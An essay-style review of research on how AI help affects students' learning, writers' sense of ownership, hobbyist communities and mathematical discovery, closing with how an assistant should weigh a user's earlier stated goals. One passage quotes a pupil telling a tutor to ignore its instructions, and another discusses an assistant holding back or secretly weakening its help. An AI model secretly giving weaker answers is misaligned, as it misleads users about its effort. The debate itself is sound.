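AI might also affect learning even when students don't use it. A student who knows that an assistant could finish her assignment in a minute may wonder why she should spend the evening on it. For *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students towards the end of an introductory programming course that allowed AI for some purposes and provided its own chatbot.

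The students wondered whether their time on assignments was well spent and whether programming would still be a useful skill. They reported less satisfaction when AI let them bypass the struggle, and some confidence that lasted only while the AI was available. Nearly all said they preferred to learn through effort, though nearly all also felt tempted to take shortcuts. Some responded by setting their own limits on AI use, while others used it in ways that went against what they thought was right.

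Thirteen volunteers from a course of about 150 can't show how common these feelings are, or whether they made anyone work less. The interviewer also showed students a one-minute video of AI writing code before asking about their motivation, which may have encouraged some of the doubts. But the interviews describe a harm that most experiments would miss. If ChatGPT's existence discourages students, it also discourages those in the group without AI, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect.

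The evidence of the temptation is firmer. In an early trial run of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 per cent of people used AI when they weren't supposed to. In a second trial run, after the researchers had made the ban more explicit, about 25 per cent did.

### Trials in which AI tutoring worked

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. In a 2025 trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues, university physics students took some lessons with an AI tutor and others in class, in a random order. The classes were a strong comparison because they used active learning, in which students work on problems during the lesson and get feedback. Students still learned more from the AI tutor, as measured straight afterwards. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) stresses that this tutor was deliberately designed, so the trial doesn't support a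 general claim that AI improves learning.

The largest trial used ordinary models with little special design. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people a practice test for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Participants then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. On a second test, taken without help, the AI groups improved by about 6 percentage points more than the video group. Their gains were statistically equivalent to those from human tutoring overall and in mathematics, but the researchers couldn't establish this for the verbal section alone.

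A study in British schools found similar results with younger pupils. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested a tutoring model with 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Pupils helped by the model went on to solve 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils helped only by human tutors. But expert tutors checked every message from the model and rewrote it if they weren't satisfied, so the study tested the model and a tutor together.

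*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared the AI platform Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly scored 13.95 marks on average, against 11.39 for the others. But nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without Medly, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

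Even ready-made solutions can teach people something. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people who practised mathematics. Those who could see worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those without help improved by less than 2 per cent. If a learner is completely stuck, a good solution may be the only way to make progress.

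The result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is the hardest to reconcile with Bastani's and Liu's. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use ChatGPT, which had no tutoring instructions. Everyone then took a test without it, and came back about a week later for another test and essay.

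Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and their new essays were somewhat better too, but these later results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the immediate test, though nobody did a week later. Leaving out the students who admitted breaking the rules cuts the immediate effect roughly in half.

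### What the pooled results say

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other randomised experiments that gave people AI while they learned and then tested them without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The plausible range is 0.08 to 0.29 standard deviations, so the average effect is very likely positive.

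Some reviews report much bigger effects. *The effectiveness of GAI-assisted teaching methods in medical education* pools 50 studies of practical exams and finds a gain of 1.48 standard deviations. This is hard to believe, given that Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10. The results of the medical studies also vary widely, and chance accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between them, so their average doesn't describe any particular way of teaching.

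Contractor and Reyes's own figure is more credible, but it is also an average over very different tools and tasks. Some of these uses of AI seem to help people and others to harm them, so the student can't use the average to decide whether to ask for the proof tonight.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the experiments compared AI with different things. In Northcutt and colleagues' trial, the comparison group watched unrelated videos and got no GRE practice beyond reviewing their mistakes, so an hour of AI tutoring gave the other group practice they would otherwise have lacked. In the Turkish classrooms and Liu's experiments, the comparison groups practised on the same problems as the AI groups, and AI let students avoid some of that practice. But both groups in Contractor and Reyes's experiment also did the same assignment, and AI helped.

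That experiment and Shen and Tamkin's both gave people GPT-4o and up to 35 minutes to learn something new, then tested them without it, but the results were opposite. The Middlebury students were told that their main task was to learn, and they earned lottery tickets for correct answers as well as for a good essay. Shen and Tamkin's programmers got a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. In Turkey, marks from the practice period counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer helped their grades immediately. Liu's participants earned the same amount whatever they did.

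This comparison suggests that an assistant does the most harm when people have a reason to finish and little reason to learn. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether people read about gene editing or wrote code, and an explanation may help more with facts than with a procedure. The idea still fits a model that Contractor and Reyes propose, in which AI makes studying more productive when it explains things but removes part of the reason to study when it writes the essay. In their model, the net effect depends on how much a student cares about learning, whether for its own sake or for a later reward.

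The way people used the AI differed accordingly. Contractor and Reyes judged from the chat logs that 61 per cent of users only worked with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9 per cent only had it do the work. This small second group handed in far better essays than people without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better. In Liu's repeated experiment, by contrast, 61 per cent mainly took answers.

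*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Contractor and Reyes randomised only access to AI and left people to decide how to use it. To find out whether the way people use AI matters, researchers have to randomise that too. The Turkish trial did this by giving some classes GPT Base and others GPT Tutor, and it is one of six such experiments that Contractor and Reyes found. In four of the six, learners whom researchers steered away from simply taking answers scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than others who used the same AI. This is the best evidence that ready answers themselves reduce learning, beyond any effect of who asks for them.

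The time students spend working may matter too. Contractor and Reyes kept everyone in the room, so students who wrote less spent the time reading and searching instead. At home, they might have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI use lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as their classmates scored just as well on the exam.

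It is less clear that beginners are at greater risk than experts. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which practice with an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, the adults who kept some of their gains were those with less education. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did as well as other beginners at writing and modifying programs on a test the next day.

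### How long the effects last

The harmful effects in the Turkish, fractions and Trio experiments all appeared within a couple of hours. Liu and colleagues tested people right after taking the AI away, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Their participants probably missed some practice and became less willing to try, and both might recover quickly. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to divide fractions in ten minutes. Shen and Tamkin's programmers didn't already know Trio, so they failed to gain a skill rather than losing one.

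Longer studies are fewer and mostly smaller. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI to 26 who programmed without it. The students without AI scored higher on a quiz immediately afterwards and again later. They also worked for about 24 minutes, compared with 16 for the AI group, so the extra time could explain some of the difference in learning.

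Benefits can also fade. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, medical students who prepared a case with a custom chatbot did clearly better in the group discussion that followed than students who prepared traditionally. On a later test of what they remembered, their advantage was small and borderline, with an average score of 1.7 out of 2 against 1.5.

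The longest record comes from competitive programming, where *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. Among most users, stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill, but this was not true of those who had qualified for the major international contests. Among recent users who had reached the main university contest, a shift towards practice with these signs was associated with better performance when AI was forbidden. Because the study was observational, it can't show whether the best programmers know how to use AI to practise more or would have improved anyway.

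*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled many studies and found no significant difference in effect between shorter and longer courses, or between versions of the model. The studies varied so much that the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Nobody has yet randomly assigned students to years with or without AI, and it would be difficult now that most students already use it.

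### Losing a skill and losing an achievement

People can recover a lost skill. A mathematics student who copies a proof in March can practise in April and do well in the June exam. But if she also wanted to find that particular proof herself, practising on other proofs won't give her that, and her exam result won't reflect the loss.

The students who programmed with ChatGPT give some idea of what losing the achievement might be like. Researchers asked them, and students who had worked without AI, to recall one line of the code they had just handed in. Of those who had worked without AI, 85 per cent could do so accurately, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. By the later test, 41 per cent of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The AI group also felt less *ownership*, the sense that a piece of work is one's own.

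Forgetting a program doesn't prove that someone didn't write it, since many professional programmers forget their own code within weeks. A student can also achieve something and learn very little from it. She might spend all weekend on a proof and finally find it through a trick that works nowhere else, which may leave her no better at proofs than before.

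## Creative work, craft and discovery: what is lost when the AI makes the thing

Even if the assistant's eleven chapters were better than the ones the novelist would have written, that wouldn't show that the assistant had helped her, because writing them herself was part of what she wanted.

She could lose four things. One is authorship, which depends on who wrote the chapters and not on how she feels about them. She may also lose ownership, the sense that the book is hers, and the motivation to revise it or start another. Finally, she misses the enjoyment of writing the ending, if she would have enjoyed it, though she might not have after months stuck on chapter nineteen.

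People can lose authorship, a sense of ownership or enjoyment and keep the others. A man who has told his uncle's joke for thirty years may feel that it is his own. An elderly writer may feel no connection to her first novel, though she wrote every word. Someone who spends an evening making up stories with an AI may enjoy it enormously but be the author of very little.

### Whose text it feels like

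Most experiments on AI and writing measure how much writers feel the text is theirs, because researchers can simply ask them. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) points out that this feeling is separate from legal ownership, and that co-writers, such as Wikipedia editors, had to negotiate over whose text was whose long before AI was involved.

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews earlier research that found people feel less ownership of a text when they write less of it themselves. Help with ideas also weakens their sense of ownership. When an AI suggests whole paragraphs, the writing may improve while ownership falls, so a developer who measured only quality would count the change as progress.

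The kind of help matters too. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes experiments in which people felt more ownership when an AI edited their text than when it wrote the text. They also felt more ownership when they worked its suggestions in by hand than when the software inserted them. Longer prompts seem to increase ownership because people put more details of their story into them, which takes thought.

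But people don't always credit authorship in line with what they feel. In one experiment, an AI wrote entire postcard messages for some people, who felt little ownership of them but didn't name the AI as the author. A later experiment, which *AnchoredAI* (2025) mentions, found that people were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI. In these cases, people's sense of ownership reflected who had written the text more accurately than the credit they gave.

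### Goals that an AI wrote

The best evidence on motivation concerns personal goals. A goal is much smaller than a novel, but either does little good if the person drops it.

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, recruited 470 American adults early in the year who had not already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. For the other half, GPT-5.2 wrote three such goals based on what each person had written, and the person retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

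A second AI model scored the goals for quality from 1 to 5, and human raters who checked 90 of them agreed closely with its scores. Participants rated everything else from 1 to 7. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations.

| | Wrote their own | AI wrote them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
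| Importance to the person | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of succeeding | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Expected difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity to the person | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15 (not significant) |

The AI's goals were far better by the usual standard, but people cared about them less. People also felt less confident about them, although Chi and colleagues had expected them to feel at least as confident because the AI's goals were better structured.

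Two weeks later, 332 people came back, in similar proportions from the two groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 73 per cent said they had acted on at least two, compared with 47 per cent of those with AI-written goals. Those who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

Chi and colleagues think ownership explains the gap. In their analysis, it accounted for at least 84 per cent of the differences in commitment, importance and confidence, and about a third of the difference in action. The quality of the goals explained none of the differences in those three ratings. The researchers measured ownership before anyone could act on a goal, so the actions can't have produced the feeling of ownership.

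However, the researchers didn't assign ownership at random, and something else could have lowered both ownership and action. The AI may have picked the wrong goals, because it had only a short reflection to go on, prompted by questions that were deliberately written not to mention goals. People who wrote their own goals could choose any part of their lives, including things they had already half decided to do. The experiment changed who chose the goals as well as who worded them, and we can't tell how much each mattered. A novelist who decides how her book ends and has an AI write the scene still makes the kind of choice that participants given AI-written goals lost.

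The participants also couldn't edit the AI's goals, although most people could in ordinary use, and the researchers relied on participants to report their own actions. Even so, the difference in reported action is large. Chi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a chatbot guided people through writing their own goals. The goals improved but people were no more committed to them, which is another reason to doubt that better wording motivates anyone.

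The drop in commitment that the analysis attributed to lost ownership was largest for people with little general confidence in their abilities, at about 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for people with high confidence. Chi and colleagues worry that less confident people are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

### Which steps writers keep

Writers disagree about which part of a text makes it theirs. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* describes research finding that academic writers care most about ideas and content, and creative writers about language and form. If so, an academic could let an AI rewrite her sentences and lose little that she values, while a novelist who did the same might feel that the book was no longer hers. In studies that *AnchoredAI* draws on, some creative writers produced more with AI and were happier with the results, but others felt less ownership and thought the work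 mediocre.

Harvard psychiatrist Robert Waldinger says in Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?* that he drafts his own text and sometimes asks an AI to improve it. He feels guilty when it does so in seconds, because he spent years learning to polish his own writing. He thinks that polishing trains the mind, since a writer has to check whether the first part of a sentence leads to the second.

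The philosopher Mathias Risse hands more of the work to AI. He gives Claude complicated arguments to comment on, considers it a co-author, and believes that anyone writing a book will now write a better one, and faster, with AI. He still judges Claude's responses himself. He learned to do that without AI, and he fears that in fifty years it will be hard to persuade people to get the education it requires.

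### Does struggle add anything?

Philosopher Zoë Johnson King tells the Harvard Gazette that she loves trying hard. She thinks people often deserve more credit for a result when they have put time, money, thought and emotion into it. Some philosophers disagree, and find a virtuoso violinist more impressive because she isn't trying. They have less reason to worry about AI making creative work easier, although their violinist still plays the music herself.

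Johnson King thinks the value of effort depends on its purpose, and that people waste it when they try hard in a foolish way. Because time and energy are limited, handing over one task can free people for a better one, though they then have to accept that they may deserve less credit for the first. She sees nothing wrong with outsourcing work that only has to serve some purpose. But she wants her own papers to reflect well on her, so it matters to her both that they are right and that she wrote them.

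Jeff Behrends, who works on ethics and technology at Harvard, says that according to nearly all the main theories of well-being, a typical good life involves hard work towards some end. The theories differ on why the work is good. It may be because success feels pleasant, because people get what they wanted, or because working for something and succeeding at it is good in itself.

The disagreement made little practical difference when people had to do the work to get the result, but it matters a great deal to the novelist now. If only pleasure counts, she should take the eleven chapters as long as they make her happier than writing would. If getting what she wants counts, the answer depends on whether she wanted to have a book or to write one. And if the labour is good in itself, she has lost something by letting the assistant do it, even if she is delighted.

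Behrends doesn't settle which theory is right. He has no worries about using AI to discover new drugs, but he recommends caution where it could disrupt how people ordinarily live. He suggests people may be better off writing their own emails, for example. This is sensible advice under uncertainty, but it won't persuade anyone who finds email a chore.

### Making what you could not have made

The people in the examples so far could have done the work without AI, but many others would never make the thing at all. A retired nurse who hears songs in her head but can't read music or play an instrument would have no song without AI. She loses no authorship by using it, and she can gain some by choosing carefully among its results, as did the man who rejected 199 images.

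If she spends a month getting the song right, her work may also be a craft. Film directors seldom operate the camera or write the score, but we still say they made the film. They need taste, patience and the ability to explain what they want. The finding about longer prompts fits this view, since people felt more ownership when they put more of their own thought into the instructions.

People who use an AI don't always direct it, though. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 an amateur mathematician, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of an unsolved problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős and no other information, and that the model solved it. Price chose a good problem, but the mathematical ideas came from the model.

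Professional researchers can be in a similar position. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a fast method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects every point in a network, which had been a major open problem for decades. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the result, then simplified and clarified it, which is skilled work but closer to editing than directing.

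The nurse's song is a good reason to build assistants that can make complete works for people. It doesn't help the novelist, who wanted to write her own ending and could have. It also leaves out anyone whose work changes because others can now easily make the same things.

### The hobbyists of decomp.dev

For years, fans rebuilt the source code of old video games by hand. They worked from the finished program, which people can hardly read, and wrote readable code that did the same thing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the fans' reasons included finding glitches to finish a game faster, modifying games, preserving lost code, running it on new machines and simply enjoying the challenge. A medium-sized game could take several active contributors years.

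The website decomp.dev indexed these projects and tracked their progress. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community. The projects were open source, so outsiders could copy a half-finished one, have an AI finish it and contribute nothing back. Others rushed out barely working PC versions of games while volunteers were still rebuilding the code. Encounter doesn't object to AI itself, and says it can speed the work up a great deal with human guidance and review.

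Encounter had designed the site to make the work feel like a game. Watching the percentage rise motivated people when every fraction of a point took real effort. Then some users began running AI models just to raise it. After that, the percentage was no longer reliable evidence of human work, even for projects whose members never used AI.

Hobbyists who enjoyed the puzzle could still pick an untouched game, work by hand and ignore the copies. But it is harder to spend years on a project that a stranger may finish over a weekend. Some decompilation communities have given up altogether, according to *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026). Chess players avoided this because their rules ban programs from the game. The hobbyists had no common rule, and some projects welcomed AI while others refused it.

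The hobbyists' aims also affect how much they lost. In a statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter says that decompiling was mainly a way to learn how beloved games work. People can still learn that from AI-recovered code if it is readable. Hobbyists who wanted to uncover it themselves have lost more. Part of the damage came from bad manners and shoddy work, which people are capable of without AI, though AI made both much easier.

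### Being first in mathematics

A hobbyist can usually find another game. A mathematician who has spent her career on one conjecture can't so easily replace it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is very hard to compute even slightly better approximate answers than existing methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career.

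Aaronson guesses that she felt every emotion at once. She could at least feel vindicated, because she had always believed the conjecture, though many colleagues doubted it. She thought the proof was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that a more natural one might still exist. She imagined a mathematics that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, which AI could check and carry out.

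In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), written after AI helped solve the Navier-Stokes problem that September, Aaronson says he doesn't expect ever to prove another theorem because anyone needs him to. If he proves one, it will be for enjoyment or edification. By late November, AI had also proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk in Berkeley two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement. The mathematician Ken Ono warned students there that their profession might not exist when they graduated, and the audience was angry. But when an AI settled a problem from 1939 that July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune (2026) that he thought it was a great time to be alive.

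People preempted one another's work long before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He had already left academia and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would write it, but he now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so. AI companies can remove that incentive for hundreds of problems in a day.

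### Does it matter who got there first?

In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman compares mathematicians to polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott hauled his sleds to the South Pole and found that Roald Amundsen had beaten him by a month. Losing the race didn't make Scott's march any easier, but he was devastated. Lederman calls discoveries a scarce resource, since nobody can be first to see a place that someone has already seen. If machines make all the discoveries, people can no longer live the kind of life Lederman grew up admiring.

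Yet Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as cures, understanding and the discoverer's joy, rather than for being first. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people.

The example works because the alien never told anyone, so Fleming had to discover penicillin for himself, and the world needed him to. OpenAI, however, published its proof. If Moshkovitz found another one tomorrow without using it, she would have done something very difficult, and her proof might be better, but people would already know whether the conjecture was true. So Lederman may be right that being first has no value of its own, but mathematicians would still have lost something if they were no longer needed to settle the question.

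Lederman thinks that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and that a world without needed work would lose that good. But he thinks love, friendship, art and chosen projects could more than make up for it. He also finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. This is convincing about medicine but less so about pure mathematics, where hardly anyone suffers while a conjecture stays open, so a quicker answer does less to make up for the loss.

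He still expects to grieve, but he doesn't take grief as proof that things have got worse. In the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, young people no longer speak the local dialects, some of which have separate words for every way of preparing chestnuts. The old people miss that world, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

### Understanding and new problems

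Understanding is the most promising thing for mathematicians to keep, because any number of people can understand the same proof, and nobody can do it for someone else. Lederman accepts that some truths are worth understanding even if a machine reached them first. Bessis opens his essay with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. By that standard, much of the work on the October results remained to be done, since Aaronson reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

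In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", meaning its focus on priority and publication records. They want universities to judge mathematicians more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where people can show what they understand. They also expect mathematicians to keep choosing which questions deserve attention, though they admit that AI may eventually do this better too.

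In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) thinks that last possibility matters less than it seems. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but it can't decide what matters to them. If someone invented alchemy, the price of gold would collapse, and nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. In the same way, he says, mathematicians may value proofs differently now that machines produce them easily. He thinks the value of mathematics lies in people's engagement with it, whether for insight, sport or the joy of the craft.

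These replies give mathematicians good reasons to continue, and Braverman's preserves their enjoyment of the work. They offer less to someone who wanted to settle a specific question. Lederman admits that the appeal to understanding hardly consoles him, because he trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it.

Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, doubted that intellectual work could survive as a sport. He wrote that people watch a high jumper to see a human being jump, but want a work of art or an idea for its own sake. Lederman replied that people might come to value such things differently. Another reader, Alex Fischer, works on quantum computing and explores caves as a hobby, because people can still be the first to map them. He thought that if AI made him useless at physics, he would go caving full time, at least until robots became good at that too.

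## Which effort to leave to the person, and who decides

A mathematician may have good reason to keep looking for proofs that a machine could find, but hardly anyone has good reason to go back to washing clothes by hand. Yet washing a week's laundry that way is difficult and takes some competence, so on Bradford's theory it is an achievement, and achievements are worth having.

Bradford, in *Achievement*, accepts that washing clothes on a washboard has this value, but replies that people nearly always have something better to do. Duties to other people, to an employer or to oneself are often stronger reasons than the value of an achievement. Many of the things that fill people's time, such as a career or raising a family, are also difficult, so they are achievements too, and more valuable ones. She adds that some people probably do wash clothes this way as a hobby.

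This answer depends on what people do with the time they save. A father who uses a washing machine and then helps his daughter build a kite has made a good exchange. But if he spends the saved time watching television, Bradford's theory seems to give him a reason to wash the clothes by hand. Bradford could reply that he needs the rest, but some readers will think that scrubbing has no value for a man who just wants clean shirts. Whoever is right, effort alone is a weak reason for an assistant to leave a task to someone.

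### Questions to ask about a task

We can identify the effort worth keeping by asking whether the skill, or having done the thing, matters to this person. We can also ask whether the difficulty is part of what they are trying to do or just gets in the way, and whether doing it themselves would cause a delay that hurts anyone else.

| Task | Does doing it matter to them? | Is the difficulty part of the goal? | Does delay cost others? |
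|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling in a work email | Rarely | No | A little |
| Finding a cure for a cancer | Often | No | Enormously |
| A chess puzzle | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctoral thesis | Usually | Yes for the argument, no for the formatting | Seldom |
| Tying shoelaces with one arm | Sometimes | Only as practice | Seldom |
| Writing up research in a second language | Sometimes | Only for someone learning the language | Sometimes |

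An assistant should correct the spelling unless the writer is a child learning to spell. The case for letting an AI find the cancer cure is just as clear. Suppose the disease kills 1,000 people a month and an AI could find a treatment six months before human researchers would. If the discovery were left to the researchers, 6,000 more people would die, and no plausible value of achievement outweighs those deaths.

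But a burden on other people doesn't settle every case. A trainee surgeon probably takes longer over an operation than a senior one, which is worse for her patients. Hospitals let trainees operate under supervision because otherwise they would run out of senior surgeons. If machines come to operate better than anyone, future patients won't need her skill, and this justification will weaken.

Most large tasks contain both kinds of difficulty. A historian who studies the seventeenth century needs to read the handwriting of the time, so learning it is part of her thesis work. An economist who only wants the grain prices from the same documents can reasonably have software read them. But it isn't always clear beforehand which kind a difficulty is. The historian might save a month by having software transcribe four hundred letters, and never notice that the writer's hand grew shaky in the last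 two years. She can usually guess better than an assistant whether copying the letters out herself would teach her anything, but she can also be wrong.

Disability shows why we have to ask about the person's goal as well as the effort. Jim, the one-armed man in Bradford's example, achieves something when he ties his shoelaces. If he is late for work, he may still prefer slip-on shoes, and it would be cruel to keep them from him for the sake of his achievement. Soon after losing the arm, he might have wanted weeks of practice with laces. Similarly, a chemist from Ankara who writes her papers in English has to struggle with "a" and "the" as well as the chemistry. That struggle doesn't improve her research, and her English-speaking rivals never face it. In the same way, the tennis players in Hassan's example earn no extra admiration for playing on a run-down court. But if the chemist is about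 to move to Manchester, she may want the assistant to explain its corrections so that she can learn from them.

### The same student in September and at midnight

The answers to these questions depend on facts about the person, and people aren't always consistent about what they want. Suppose the mathematics student tells her assistant in September that she wants to learn to find proofs herself, and asks it not to give her full solutions. One night in November, twenty minutes before a midnight deadline, she has one problem left and no ideas, so she asks for the whole proof. Her course allows AI on homework, so she wouldn't be cheating.

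If the assistant always follows her latest request, it writes the proof. That makes it predictable, which has some value. But then her September request had no effect, even though she made it with nights like this in mind.

If the assistant follows her September plan, it gives her a hint and she probably misses the deadline. People do bind themselves in this way, for instance by giving a friend their cigarettes to look after. But her plan may be out of date, because she may have changed her degree since September or spent the week in hospital with her mother. Refusing also won't achieve much if she has another assistant open in the next tab.

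*Reflective endorsement* is the approval a person would give to a kind of help after thinking it over, as opposed to wanting it in the moment. It doesn't automatically favour September or November. She might approve of one emergency proof but disapprove of a habit. Suppose there are ten sets of homework, and copying a set gains her two marks she would otherwise lose. Because each copied set leaves her with less practice to fall back on, the first loses her half a mark in the exam, the second a whole mark, the third one and a half, and so on. If she copies three sets, she gains six marks and loses three. If she copies all ten, she gains twenty and loses twenty-seven and a half.

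Copying a fourth set gains her as many marks as it loses, so if she cares only about marks, she should want an assistant that gives her solutions to copy three or four times a term, and less often if she also cares about finding proofs for its own sake. An assistant that sees only tonight's conversation can't tell how many emergencies she has already had this term.

Nobody can observe reflective endorsement directly. The student hasn't done the thinking yet, so the assistant would have to predict where it would lead, and that prediction could easily turn into the assistant's own opinion of how students should live. Her view may also change over time. The morning after a failed exam, she might wish the assistant had refused, but ten years later, in a job that requires no proofs, she might be glad it gave in.

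Asking her is much easier. The assistant could remind her in one sentence of what she said in September and ask whether tonight is an exception. If she says yes, it should give her the proof. This takes a few seconds and lets her do the reflecting herself. Without an answer, the assistant has to weigh the probabilities, as in the earlier example, where a hint became the better choice once the chance that the person cared approached a third.

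### When a teacher or an employer has a say

Other people sometimes have a say in which effort to leave to the person. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec includes an example in which a company has told its AI algebra tutor to give hints and never the full solution. A pupil who has to work out a garden's dimensions from a description tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant suggests working through it together and asks how to turn the description into an equation. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so the pupil can't cancel the company's rule.

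This seems right for a fourteen-year-old in an algebra class, where the teacher knows what the exercise is for, but it would be much harder to defend for an adult who does algebra at home for fun.

A teacher could also leave homework unrestricted and control only the test. Mahmut Özer, Matjaž Perc and Hande Tanberkan Özçelik propose that students may prepare with any resource, including language models, but should produce the final evidence of their learning at school under supervision. Downes (2026) objects in *Human Agency and Epistemic Authority Under Generative Artificial Intelligence* that this is impractical because education has always been short of people to examine students' work in person.

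The proposal mainly protects effort as evidence. If a student copies all term, the supervised exam will reveal it, but too late to help her. Still, knowing the exam is coming gives her a reason to learn, which seemed to matter in the tutoring experiments.

Employers can decide what paid work is for, but they have no say over how an employee writes her own novel. A firm that hires junior programmers because it wants senior ones in five years may reasonably have them write some code without AI, or tell them to use it when a release is due on Friday.

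### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (22 January 2026) introduced the constitution, which accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. In it, Askell and colleagues warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who does them good, not out of compulsion. They ask Claude to be careful about dependence when someone has said they want to improve, and wherever else it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest.

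Askell and colleagues worry just as much about the opposite mistake, in which Claude assumes too much about what a user "really" wants. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect the person's right to decide. They hope Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. They write that people generally find paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and see support for a person's growth as a sign of real care.

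These passages don't settle what Claude should do at midnight. The student has said she wants to improve, which is a reason not to give her the proof, but her homework is also her own business. Askell and colleagues leave such conflicts to Claude's judgement. They want it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they list asking unnecessary clarifying questions on simple tasks as one of its possible faults.

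Askell and colleagues are firmer about how Claude may hold back. If it gives only part of the help, it should say so, and it shouldn't give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that this is the best it can do. Claude could therefore tell the student that it is giving her a hint instead of the proof, but it couldn't pretend to be stuck. If she knows Claude is holding back, she can argue with the decision or go elsewhere. They don't require Claude to give its reasons for declining, which makes sense for dangerous requests but less sense here, because the student can't withdraw her September request unless she knows it is the reason.

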